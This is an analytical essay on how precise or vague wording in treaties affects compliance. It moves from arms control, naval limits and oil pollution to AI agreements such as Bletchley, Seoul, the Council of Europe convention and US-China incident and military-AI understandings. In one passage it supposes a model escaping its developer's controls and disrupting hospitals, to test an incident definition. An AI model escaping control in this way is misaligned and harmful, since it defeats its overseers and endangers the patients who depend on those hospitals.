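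A blast of 200 tons would count as a nuclear explosion under any reading, so a definition would not have settled this case. A definition would matter more for tests equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT, which the seismic network has little chance of identifying. A numerical threshold might not have helped much either. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but Rombach notes that mutual accusations of cheating helped delay that treaty's entry into force until 1990.

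The CTBT provides for consultations and on-site inspections in cases like this, but only once it is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified the treaty and that Russia blames the United States for the delay. Osugi points out that even under the full procedures, the member states, not the organization's scientists, would make the final judgement about an event.

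Until then, general treaty law obliges signatories not to defeat the treaty's purpose, unless they make clear that they do not intend to join. The United States said in October 2025 that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, which does not clearly rule it out. That same month, President Donald Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Rusten notes that this could mean full underground explosions, very small ones or experiments without any explosion. The energy secretary said it meant no explosions, but AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reports that a State Department official said in February 2026 that the country was ready for low-yield tests. An American low-yield nuclear explosion would break the standard that Washington accuses Beijing of violating.

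As of October 2026, nobody had independently confirmed the accusation. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia and China deny carrying out tests. On 30 September, the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026) set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* that Washington was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Rusten proposes installing neutron detectors at test sites, which could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Governments could then check compliance with the zero-yield reading directly, without first agreeing on a definition or waiting for the treaty to enter into force.

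### The Washington Naval Treaty

The five powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 stated clearly what it limited. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also specified how to weigh a ship, with its crew and ammunition aboard but without fuel.

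The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set no limit on the number of cruisers, and within a few years all five navies were building them up to the 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns above which a warship counted as a capital ship. Britain had some new cruisers just below those figures and wanted to keep them, but most cruisers of the time were much smaller and carried six-inch guns. A navy that built smaller cruisers than the treaty allowed risked facing stronger ones that were also legal.

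Navies also put more effort into other types of ship. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished capital ships into large aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. The treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it from counting toward the country's limit.

After a 1927 conference failed to agree on cruiser numbers, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended carrier limits to small carriers and set separate limits for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan responded with the *Mogami* class, built with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, which it later replaced with eight-inch guns. The United States built large cruisers with fifteen six-inch guns.

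The Washington treaty still achieved its main purpose. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of capital ships and built very few new ones for more than a decade, and the race in cruisers was cheaper than the race in battleships it replaced. The precise limits worked for the ships they covered, but designers could also see from them exactly which ships they could still build.

### How governments handled the disputes

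| Term or limit | What the parties had agreed | Where they took the dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heavy" missile | No definition | Standing Consultative Commission, then the SALT II talks | Definition in 1979 that allowed the SS-19 |
| "Other physical principles" | To discuss future limits | Mainly the US Congress | Narrow reading restored in 1993 |
| "Nuclear explosion" | A shared reading outside the text | Diplomacy and public statements | Accusation against China unresolved |
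| Cruiser size | Exact tonnage and gun limits | Conferences in 1927 and 1930 | New limits, then new designs around them |

The Standing Consultative Commission had equal numbers of Americans and Soviets and could not impose an answer. When the United States raised the SS-19 there in 1975, the Soviet side could reply that it had never agreed to the American definition. The commission was better suited to working out details of measures both governments had already accepted, such as procedures for dismantling old launchers.

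Congress had more influence over the ABM dispute because it controlled the money for the tests, but it could restrain only the American government. If the Soviet Union had adopted its own broad reading, Moscow would have had no independent legislature to object.

### What is a unilateral statement worth?

A statement by one side does not bind another that has refused to accept it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a document that one party makes when concluding a treaty counts as part of the treaty's context only if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. The American statement on heavy missiles even weakened the American case, because it recorded that the Soviet Union had refused to agree to a definition.

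The United States treated Soviet statements the same way. In May 1972 Semenov declared that the Soviet Union could have more missile submarines if America's NATO allies added to theirs. Smith rejected this twice, the second time on the day his delegation made its statement about heavy missiles. The United States could hardly argue that its own unaccepted statement bound Moscow while denying that Semenov's had any force.

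A unilateral statement is more useful when it concerns what the speaker will do. In 1972 the United States announced that it might leave the ABM Treaty if there was no fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. This warning did not need Soviet consent, because the treaty gave each side a right to withdraw. The two sides reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

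Other governments can also accept a statement by raising no objection. According to the US analysis of the test ban, every negotiating party understood which experiments would continue, because Clinton had announced them in August 1995, before the text was final. This is stronger evidence of agreement than the statement on heavy missiles, which the Soviet Union had openly declined to accept, but weaker than a written confirmation. The ABM Treaty's records at FAS show that the Americans asked in January 1972 whether the ban on mobile ABM systems covered all launchers and radars that were not permanently fixed, and that the Soviet delegation later confirmed that the two sides had a common understanding.

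The Americans might have obtained a similar confirmation on heavy missiles by refusing to sign without one, or by offering a limit loose enough to allow the SS-19. They accepted roughly that limit seven years later, after the Soviet Union had deployed the missile.

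## Do states keep precise commitments better than vague ones?

Governments may word commitments precisely mainly where they already intend to comply, so a good record of keeping precise commitments does not prove that precision improves compliance. Individual disputes, such as the one over "heavy" missiles, can't settle whether it does, so researchers have compared many texts or looked for cases in which something other than the parties' intentions determined the wording.

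### How precision could improve compliance

Precise wording makes a breach easier for other governments and domestic campaigners to see, and harder for the offender to explain away. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) gives the example of a government that promised to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical and has destroyed 500. It has plainly fallen short. If it had promised to destroy "substantial quantities", it could claim to have kept its promise. It would have a similar excuse if the text required only "efforts" or made an exception for national security.

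A precise term can also help governments that would each accept several outcomes but have to settle on one, because it makes one outcome stand out. Game theorists call such an outcome a focal point. If two neighbours both expect a border to follow the line in an old treaty, neither gains much by holding out for a different line.

Precision might also make compliance worse. Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin argued in 2000 that exact trade commitments show industries in advance how much they stand to lose, which gives them a reason to lobby against compliance. Linos and Pegram suggest that a government under pressure may put its effort into the precise parts of an agreement and neglect the vague ones.

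### The selection problem

Simply comparing how often states keep precise and vague promises can mislead if the precise ones tend to be easier to keep. Suppose, using invented figures, that governments keep 90 percent of easy promises and 40 percent of hard ones, regardless of wording. If 80 percent of the precise promises are easy but only 20 percent of the vague ones are, governments will keep 80 percent of the precise promises and 50 percent of the vague ones. The gap is 30 percentage points, even though the wording has no effect.

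A simple comparison can also make precision look less useful than it is. Global Anticorruption Blog's *More on International Principles for Anticorruption Agencies* (2015) points out that governments may insist on firm language where they are most worried about cheating.

Some selection happens when states decide whether to join a treaty. Sandholtz, Zvobgo and colleagues find in *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter For Ratification?* that the number of demanding obligations in a human rights treaty affects whether states ratify it. If a demanding treaty attracts mainly states that already respect the rights in it, its members will have a good record whether or not the treaty changes their behavior.

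### Firm and flexible wording in the Paris Principles

The best evidence on selection comes from the Paris Principles, a text that governments had little chance to weaken. In 1991 fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions, independent agencies that monitor a government's record. Few were government delegates, and few expected to produce a formal document. Four participants, from institutions in Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted the Principles behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted them on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed them unchanged two years later.

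Linos and Pegram studied institutions in 107 countries and recorded which of 22 safeguards each one had when it was set up. The Principles use firm wording for eight of these safeguards, such as establishing the institution by law, and flexible wording (vague, optional or conditional) for nine, such as the power to hear individual complaints. They omit the other five, which include protection against dismissal without cause.

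Among institutions created after the Paris meeting, the estimated probability of having a safeguard was 74 percent if the Principles worded it firmly and 55 percent if they omitted it. Flexible wording did no better than omission. The gap between firm wording and omission was 13 percentage points in democracies (73 versus 60 percent) and 39 in authoritarian states (81 versus 42 percent), though the estimate for authoritarian states is based on only 21 countries.

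They also compared institutions created before and after the meeting.

| Estimated probability of a safeguard | Firm wording, before and after | Flexible wording, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 65% → 78% | 65% → 58% |
| Democracies | 65% → 76% | 65% → 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% → 81% | 64% → 44% |

The fall from 64 to 44 percent suggests that authoritarian governments made up for adopting the firmly worded safeguards by leaving out others. This result is more tentative, because the "before" and "after" institutions belong to different countries. But something similar happened in Chile, which was a democracy by the time it created its institution in 2009. Its institution could not hear individual complaints, a power common in Latin America. A government minister defended the omission by arguing that the Principles did not treat the power as indispensable.

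The evidence suggests that the drafters did not reserve firm wording for the easy safeguards. Institutions that existed before the meeting had, on average, 63 percent of the safeguards that later received firm wording and 64 percent of those that received flexible wording. Experts surveyed afterwards rated the two groups almost equally hard to introduce. They considered the firmly worded safeguards somewhat more important, but adjusting for this barely changed the main result. Much of the wording seems to have depended on who happened to attend. Latin American ombudsmen, officials who investigate citizens' complaints, were badly under-represented, and many of their typical powers were weakly worded or left out.

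The study is less conclusive about precision itself. The Principles mostly use "shall" for firm recommendations and "may" for flexible ones, a difference that Abbott and colleagues would probably class as one of obligation rather than precision. A network of institutions also gave "A" grades to members that had all the firmly recommended features, so the wording may have mattered partly because the network checked whether members followed it.

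Linos and Pegram also found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have created institutions sooner if the text's wording had been more flexible.

### Oil discharges and tanker equipment

Tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater for ballast, wash out others, and pump the oily water into the sea. This discharged about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or some 400 tons on an average voyage. Ronald Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995) compares two ways MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, tried to stop these discharges.

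One set of rules limited how much oil captains could discharge. Near coasts, the discharge could leave no visible trace. Farther out, a ship could release up to 60 litres per mile, and its total for the voyage could not exceed 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a ship with a capacity of 100,000 tons, that is less than 7 tons.

The other set required equipment. Depending on its age, a large tanker had to have separate ballast tanks, a system for washing its tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both.

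Tanker owners almost universally installed the required equipment, but captains often ignored the limits on discharging oil. In his 1994 book, *Intentional oil pollution at sea*, Mitchell titled the chapter on those limits "A Failed Strategy". In an article from the same year, he attributes the success of regulation to rules that prevented most violations (Mitchell 1994).

Owners complied better with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though they liked the equipment rules less, so willingness to comply does not explain this difference. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful operation under the discharge limits could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have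 cost even more.

Precision does not explain it either, since a limit of 1/15,000 is about as exact as a rule can be. The difference was that missing equipment was easier to observe than illegal discharges. Aircraft and naval patrols could catch only some discharges at sea, and if a ship exceeded the limit per mile, only the country where it was registered could prosecute. But an inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had the right equipment, and the port state could detain it if not. A precise rule makes a breach easier to prove only if somebody can observe the conduct it covers.

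### Clear law in territorial disputes

Huth, Croco and Appel (2011), in *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?*, tested the focal-point explanation on territorial disputes between 1945 and 2000. They asked when states negotiated instead of using force, when they reached a final settlement, and when they preferred a court or arbitrator to direct talks. They expected law to help if the relevant principles were unambiguous and clearly favoured one side, and found strong, consistent support for this.

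Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) argue in *Bringing Law to the Table* that when the law is clear, the state with the stronger legal claim pushes for and gets better terms in negotiated settlements.

In these studies, clarity counts only when it comes with a legal advantage for one side, so they do not show that precise law helps when two claims are evenly matched. They also measure whether states settle a dispute, not whether they keep a promise afterwards. Selection is less of a problem than in most treaty research, because governments rarely wrote the relevant law with the present dispute in mind. Still, a state may have clear legal title because it has long controlled the land, and that control could itself make settlement easier.

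Clear law can raise the risk of escalation once fighting has begun, according to a summary of *Law and the Use of Force in World Politics* (Huth, Croco and Appel, 2012).

### Measuring wording by computer

In a text analysis of 21 European Union directives from 1999 to 2003, vaguer wording was associated with poorer compliance. The vagueness score was the percentage of vague words, such as "may" and "perhaps", minus the percentage of concrete ones, such as "must" and "never". A directive sets goals that each member state must write into national law, even if its government opposed the directive. To measure compliance, law graduates from the member states judged in 299 cases whether national legislation had met those goals fully and on time.

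A one-point increase in that score lowered the probability of compliance by 8 percentage points, after adjustment for the directive's length and each government's preferences and administrative resources. Moving from a fairly precise directive (the 20th percentile) to a fairly vague one (the 80th) lowered it by 11 points. The effect was no stronger among governments that disliked the directive, which suggests that honest confusion, as well as evasion, may be part of the explanation. But the sample included only 21 texts, and the subjects EU governments leave vague may be harder to legislate on for other reasons.

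Counting words is also a crude way to measure precision. Another crude method measures vagueness by the share of sentences that contain a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable". The average across the founding texts of 76 international organizations is 9.3 percent. The Helsinki Final Act scores highest, at 23.4 percent, although Abbott and colleagues consider it highly precise. The short declaration that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations scores zero, probably because it contains so few detailed commitments that such words could qualify.

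Researchers can use language models to assess whole passages instead of single words. In *Measuring the Depth of Trade Agreements with Large Language Models*, Cortina Escudero and Dür (2026) used an open-source model to rate hundreds of trade agreements for depth, meaning how far an agreement restrains governments. Its ratings closely matched those of human experts. Researchers need to measure both depth and precision to tell whether governments kept a promise because it was precise or because it was easy.

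### A randomized trial with lawyers

In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) avoided the selection problem by assigning the treaty's wording at random. In the trial, 450 lawyers and advanced law students advised on whether a new satellite fell under an imaginary treaty that allowed each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites. Some participants received specific definitions and others a more general text. The satellite had either an ordinary design or a new kind of orbit. The client was either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite and wanted to launch it.

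Specific wording worked best for the ordinary satellite, which participants readily classified as restricted, and worst for the novel one. Canfil estimates that combining specific wording with new technology had a permissive effect of 4.8 points on a seven-point scale. The general text produced fairly restrictive advice about both satellites. Working for the inventing government made little difference (about 0.3 points, not statistically significant).

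Canfil concludes that general terms such as "vehicle" hold up better against new technology than lists, while vague terms invite dispute. The trial supports the claim about lists more strongly than the claim about vagueness, because the general text combined two general provisions with two vague ones, and no participant received a text that was only vague. Participants were also competing for prizes for clear and persuasive briefs, and governments do not always follow their lawyers' advice.

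Canfil's real example is novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. In 2018, attackers in England used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed lists did not include novichok until additions took effect in June 2020. Canfil regards the gap as a loophole created by precision. But the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, so the attack was already illegal. The gap mattered mainly for what states had to declare and open to inspection.

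### Compliance and effect

A government may keep a precise promise because it requires little or no change in behavior. Vague promises can be undemanding too. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, find that ambiguity leads states to make more cautious pledges, which they are then more likely to keep. They also suggest that some states with ambiguous targets would pledge more if there were less ambiguity. Counting only kept pledges would therefore make ambiguity look successful, even though it may be holding back emissions cuts.

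Whether precision appears to help can also depend on whether researchers count any action as compliance or only full compliance. UN committees and regional courts send governments recommendations and rulings on human rights. Haglund and Hillebrecht (2025), in *Moving the Needle*, find that highly precise recommendations make governments less likely to do nothing, but make full compliance more difficult. Both effects are plausible, since a detailed recommendation gives officials a definite place to start but also more requirements to meet. Governments did not write these texts, which reduces one source of selection, though a human rights body may write more precisely about some problems than others.

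A state may comply fully with a recommendation without achieving its purpose. For example, a government could pass the exact law on domestic violence that a committee asked for and then fail to enforce it. In *International Human Rights Recommendations at Home*, Haglund, Hillebrecht and Read therefore separate compliance with recommendations on women's rights from progress towards the broader norms behind them.

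Compliance with the tanker rules can differ widely from their effect. A 100,000-ton ship that cut its discharge from 400 tons to 40 would still have broken MARPOL's limit of about 7 tons, but would have kept 360 tons of oil out of the sea. A ship that had always discharged 5 tons would have complied without changing anything.

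## What have AI agreements left undefined, and who fills the gaps?

An inspector can tell whether a tanker meets MARPOL's equipment rules because the treaty specifies the equipment. AI agreements since 2023 are rarely so specific. Governments and companies have promised special care with "frontier" models, limits on "intolerable" risks and warnings of "serious" incidents. In most cases, whoever made the promise decides what those words cover.

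### "Frontier AI" at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. The declaration is a political commitment with no legal force. It gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, and some potentially harmful narrow systems, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

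Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. Their definition is close to the Bletchley one but leaves out narrow systems, so a program that can only design molecules would not count, however dangerous. The definition also drops the word "today's" and refers to "the most advanced models".

The word "today's" made the Bletchley description ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the best models of that month set a permanent minimum, and more models pass it every year. If it means the day the declaration is applied, the minimum rises with the technology, and only a few models meet it at any one time. The International Court of Justice faced a similar choice over "comercio" and preferred the later meaning, but "commerce" is a generic term in a permanent treaty, while "today's" could well refer to a fixed date.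 The Seoul wording fits the second reading better.

This choice makes a large difference. Suppose the best model of November 2023 scored 100 on a test of general ability, and four current models score 400, 380, 250 and 120.

| Reading of the frontier | Current models that count |
|---|---|
| At least as good as the best of November 2023 | All four |
| At least as good as the best today | 400 only |
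| Within 10 percent of the best today | 400 and 380 |

Neither text includes a margin, but without one a strict reader would count only the world's best model as frontier AI. The size of the margin also determines how long a model counts. If the best score doubles every year at a steady rate, a model that leads on the day of its release stays within 10 percent of the leader for about eight weeks, and within 50 percent for a year. Once it falls outside the margin, it is no longer frontier AI, although it can do as much harm as before.

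The moving reading makes sense for studying unfamiliar models before anyone relies on them. The fixed reading makes more sense for controlling dangerous abilities, because these remain dangerous after a better model appears. The Bletchley Declaration supports both aims, since it warns of catastrophic harm and of capabilities that nobody fully understands.

If the frontier is read as moving, someone has to decide where it is, and neither text specifies who. In practice no single score ranks models, and a model can lead in programming and lag in biology. The strongest models may also be unreleased, so a company testing its own models cannot be sure it is comparing them with the strongest. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models and systems, so a company that judges its model to be slightly behind the frontier has no commitments to meet for that model.

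### The thresholds companies wrote

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigates them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This promise is strict, but the company chooses the thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025.

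The companies chose different tests. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the test is whether a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In Meta's February 2025 framework, it is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that existing tools do not make possible.

OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, while Meta's moves with the technology. If a competitor released a model that helps novices make a pathogen, and nobody withdrew it, a second model with the same ability would still reach OpenAI's threshold. On a literal reading, it might not meet Meta's, because it would not uniquely enable anything. Meta's approach makes some sense, because withholding the second model would prevent little harm. But if every company used that test, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for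 the rest.

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and conclude, by its own judgement, that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Companies sometimes interpret their own thresholds cautiously. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model passed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that it did. Earlier that month, however, Anthropic had amended the security standard those safeguards had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but no other signatory or government had to approve either of them.

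Laws adopted since then in California and New York, and the EU's AI Act, turn parts of these promises into legal duties for some developers. They reduce the companies' discretion in those jurisdictions, but the Seoul signatories' promises remain unchanged elsewhere.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Unlike the Bletchley and Seoul texts, the convention is a treaty. It defines an AI system broadly and does not use the idea of a frontier, so its scope does not change when a better model appears.

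The treaty's duties are open-ended. Parties must take "appropriate" measures, which they may adjust to the severity and probability of harm, and ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight. Each party must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Like the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, this clause makes the government's own opinion part of the test.

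The negotiators disagreed most sharply about how to treat private companies. The United States and several other countries outside the EU wanted the treaty to bind only public authorities unless a state chose otherwise, while the EU wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise, every party must address the risks from private actors, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare which method it has chosen, and can change its declaration at any time. Other governments will therefore know how a party interprets its duty, which they don't under the Bletchley Declaration, but they will have little basis for objecting if its measures are weak.

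The convention does not cover national defence, and it does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. No court has jurisdiction over disputes between the parties. A conference of the parties can recommend interpretations, but the parties must settle disagreements by negotiation or other peaceful means. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the convention's general provisions would lead governments to apply it differently.

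The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory ratified it in the first year. The conference that could narrow the open terms depends on the treaty being in force, so signing alone does not give a government a seat on a functioning conference.

### A threshold that few can read

In August 2026 the US government completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of up to 30 days, a role for "trusted partners", and a classified threshold. The White House reviewed the framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

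A classified threshold may be precise, and the companies that know it can plan a release around it. A developer that does not know it has to guess how officials will judge its model, like Kaplow's factory manager under a ban on "hazardous substances". Kaplow defined a rule by how much people know in advance, so on his account the same threshold is a rule for companies that know it and a standard for those that do not.

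The government may have good reasons to keep the threshold secret. Publishing it could reveal which dangerous abilities officials can detect, and a developer could train a model to score just below it, much as navies built cruisers up to the Washington treaty's limits. Those reasons justify hiding a test's details from the public, but they do not explain why only some American developers should know the threshold.

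### "Super Intelligence" and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new official documents. The order uses the term much more broadly than researchers, who generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that SI takes over the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which could include a bank's credit-scoring program.

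The order left existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged. It also told Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new legal definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November. He could propose changes to the statutory definition of AI, but only Congress can enact them, and the order could not set Congress a deadline. Stanciuc adds that the only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, 65 percent of whom preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

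The official who drafts a definition has considerable influence even if Congress has the last word, because legislators often start from the draft they are given. Six days before Trump signed the order, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation. Wiley expects the themes of that speech to shape the proposal. The firm also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international technical standards.

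On the same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the accord as a separate document from the order, and *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation.

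### Warning each other of AI incidents

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, proposed that their countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The two officials met in New York on 20 September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

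The statements after the Washington summit no longer contained that condition. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official versions side by side. They are almost identical, but the White House announced a "communication channel for SI incidents" and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". In November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents".

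| When | Who described the trigger | Incidents that would call for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 September | Reports of the proposal | Those that threaten national security |
| 25–26 September | White House | "SI incidents" |
| 26 September | China's State Council | "AI incidents" |
| 10 November | Bessent | Serious ones |

The incidents an agreement covers depend on how it qualifies the term "AI incidents". Suppose a Chinese model escapes its developer's controls and disrupts hospitals in a third country. The incident is serious, but if the agreement covered only threats to national security, China could decide that this one threatened nobody's. Without any qualifier, the agreement would cover both this case and a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund. "Serious" would exclude the refund, but the government responsible for the model would judge whether anything larger qualified,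 and it would usually be the only one that knew the facts.

A government may also be free to stay silent about an incident it does consider serious. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* describes a channel that would let either side alert the other, but would not necessarily require it to. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

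Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others "forthwith" of certain nuclear accidents. It lists the kinds of facility and activity involved and the information a state must provide. But the duty depends on whether a release of radiation across a border could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, a phrase the convention does not define. The negotiators left that difficult judgement open but settled most of the other details. The US–China channel also leaves a difficult judgement open, and so far it lacks such details.

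The difference between "SI" and "AI" matters less for now because American law gives both the same scope. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) report that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls the technology AI throughout. If Congress later gave "super intelligence" a narrower meaning, American officials could read the channel as covering only the most powerful systems, while the Chinese text would still refer to AI in general. The 1979 successor to the Shanghai Communiqué had a similar mismatch between "acknowledges" in the English text and *chengren* in the Chinese.

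Both governments can be specific when they act alone. According to EconoTimes, two ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to China's export-control list, partly to address the risk of AI escaping control. A country that writes its own list can revise it without a rival's consent and does not have to reveal what it fears most about its own models.

### "Major military actions"

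Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the commitment from that interview, which differ in meaning.

The differences are easier to see in a test case where an officer launches a swarm of armed drones that find and attack targets by themselves. The officer can recall the drones but does not approve each attack.

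| Bessent's wording | Is the swarm allowed? |
|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Probably not, because the drones choose targets alone |
| No autonomy "for major military actions" | It depends on what counts as "major" and as "autonomous" |
| No "major military operation" launched "without a human being involved" | Yes, because an officer launched it |

Bessent was speaking off the cuff, so it would be unfair to read his words as closely as a treaty, but neither government has published a more careful version. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

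The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article attributes this only to Xi and does not say that Trump agreed. It is compatible with the American account, which contains a commitment about military action, but it does not mention military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

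"Major" is vague. A nuclear strike is a major military action, but a cyberattack on a power grid or the automatic interception of a few missiles might not be. "Autonomous" is a bigger problem, because the two governments have defined it differently. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, China listed several basic features of such a weapon, including that no human controls it at any point in the task and that it cannot be stopped once it has started. The drone swarm is autonomous under the American definition but not under the Chinese one, since the officer can recall it.

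The same two governments used clearer wording in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so each could quote the other's statement. The wording left "human control" open to interpretation, but it clearly applied to nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding covers far more kinds of force and has a weaker textual basis.

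Compliance would also be hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher but cannot show whether a person or a program gave the order to fire. Commanders could break even a precisely worded rule without being seen, as captains far out at sea could break MARPOL's discharge limits.

### Who may define the terms

The table brings together the main open terms, the people who can give them content, and any deadline.

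| Text | Open term | Who may define it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Today's most advanced models" | Each government and developer | No date |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "Intolerable" risk | Each company | February 2025, open to revision |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "Other appropriate measures" for private actors | Each party, by declaration | On signing or ratifying, open to change |
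| US testing framework, August 2026 | Which models cross the threshold | US government | Already set, but classified |
| Executive Order 14434 | "Super Intelligence" | Kratsios proposes, Congress decides | Proposal due 28 November 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | "Serious" incident | The government sending the warning | No date |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | "Major military actions" | Each government | No date |

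The US testing framework has a threshold and the executive order has a deadline, partly because one government could set each of them alone. The two understandings between the United States and China have neither. No instrument in the table leaves a decision to a court or an independent body. The closest is the convention's conference of the parties, which can only make recommendations.

### Does open wording favour the strongest?

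Rapid technical change is the best argument for open wording in these agreements. If the Bletchley negotiators had listed the kinds of model that worried them in 2023, they might have described chatbots and missed the teams of agents that came later. The words "highly capable general-purpose" cover both. Canfil's trial with lawyers supports this argument, since specific definitions worked worst for the new kind of satellite. Open wording also helped bring China and the United States into the same declaration, which a dispute over definitions could have prevented.

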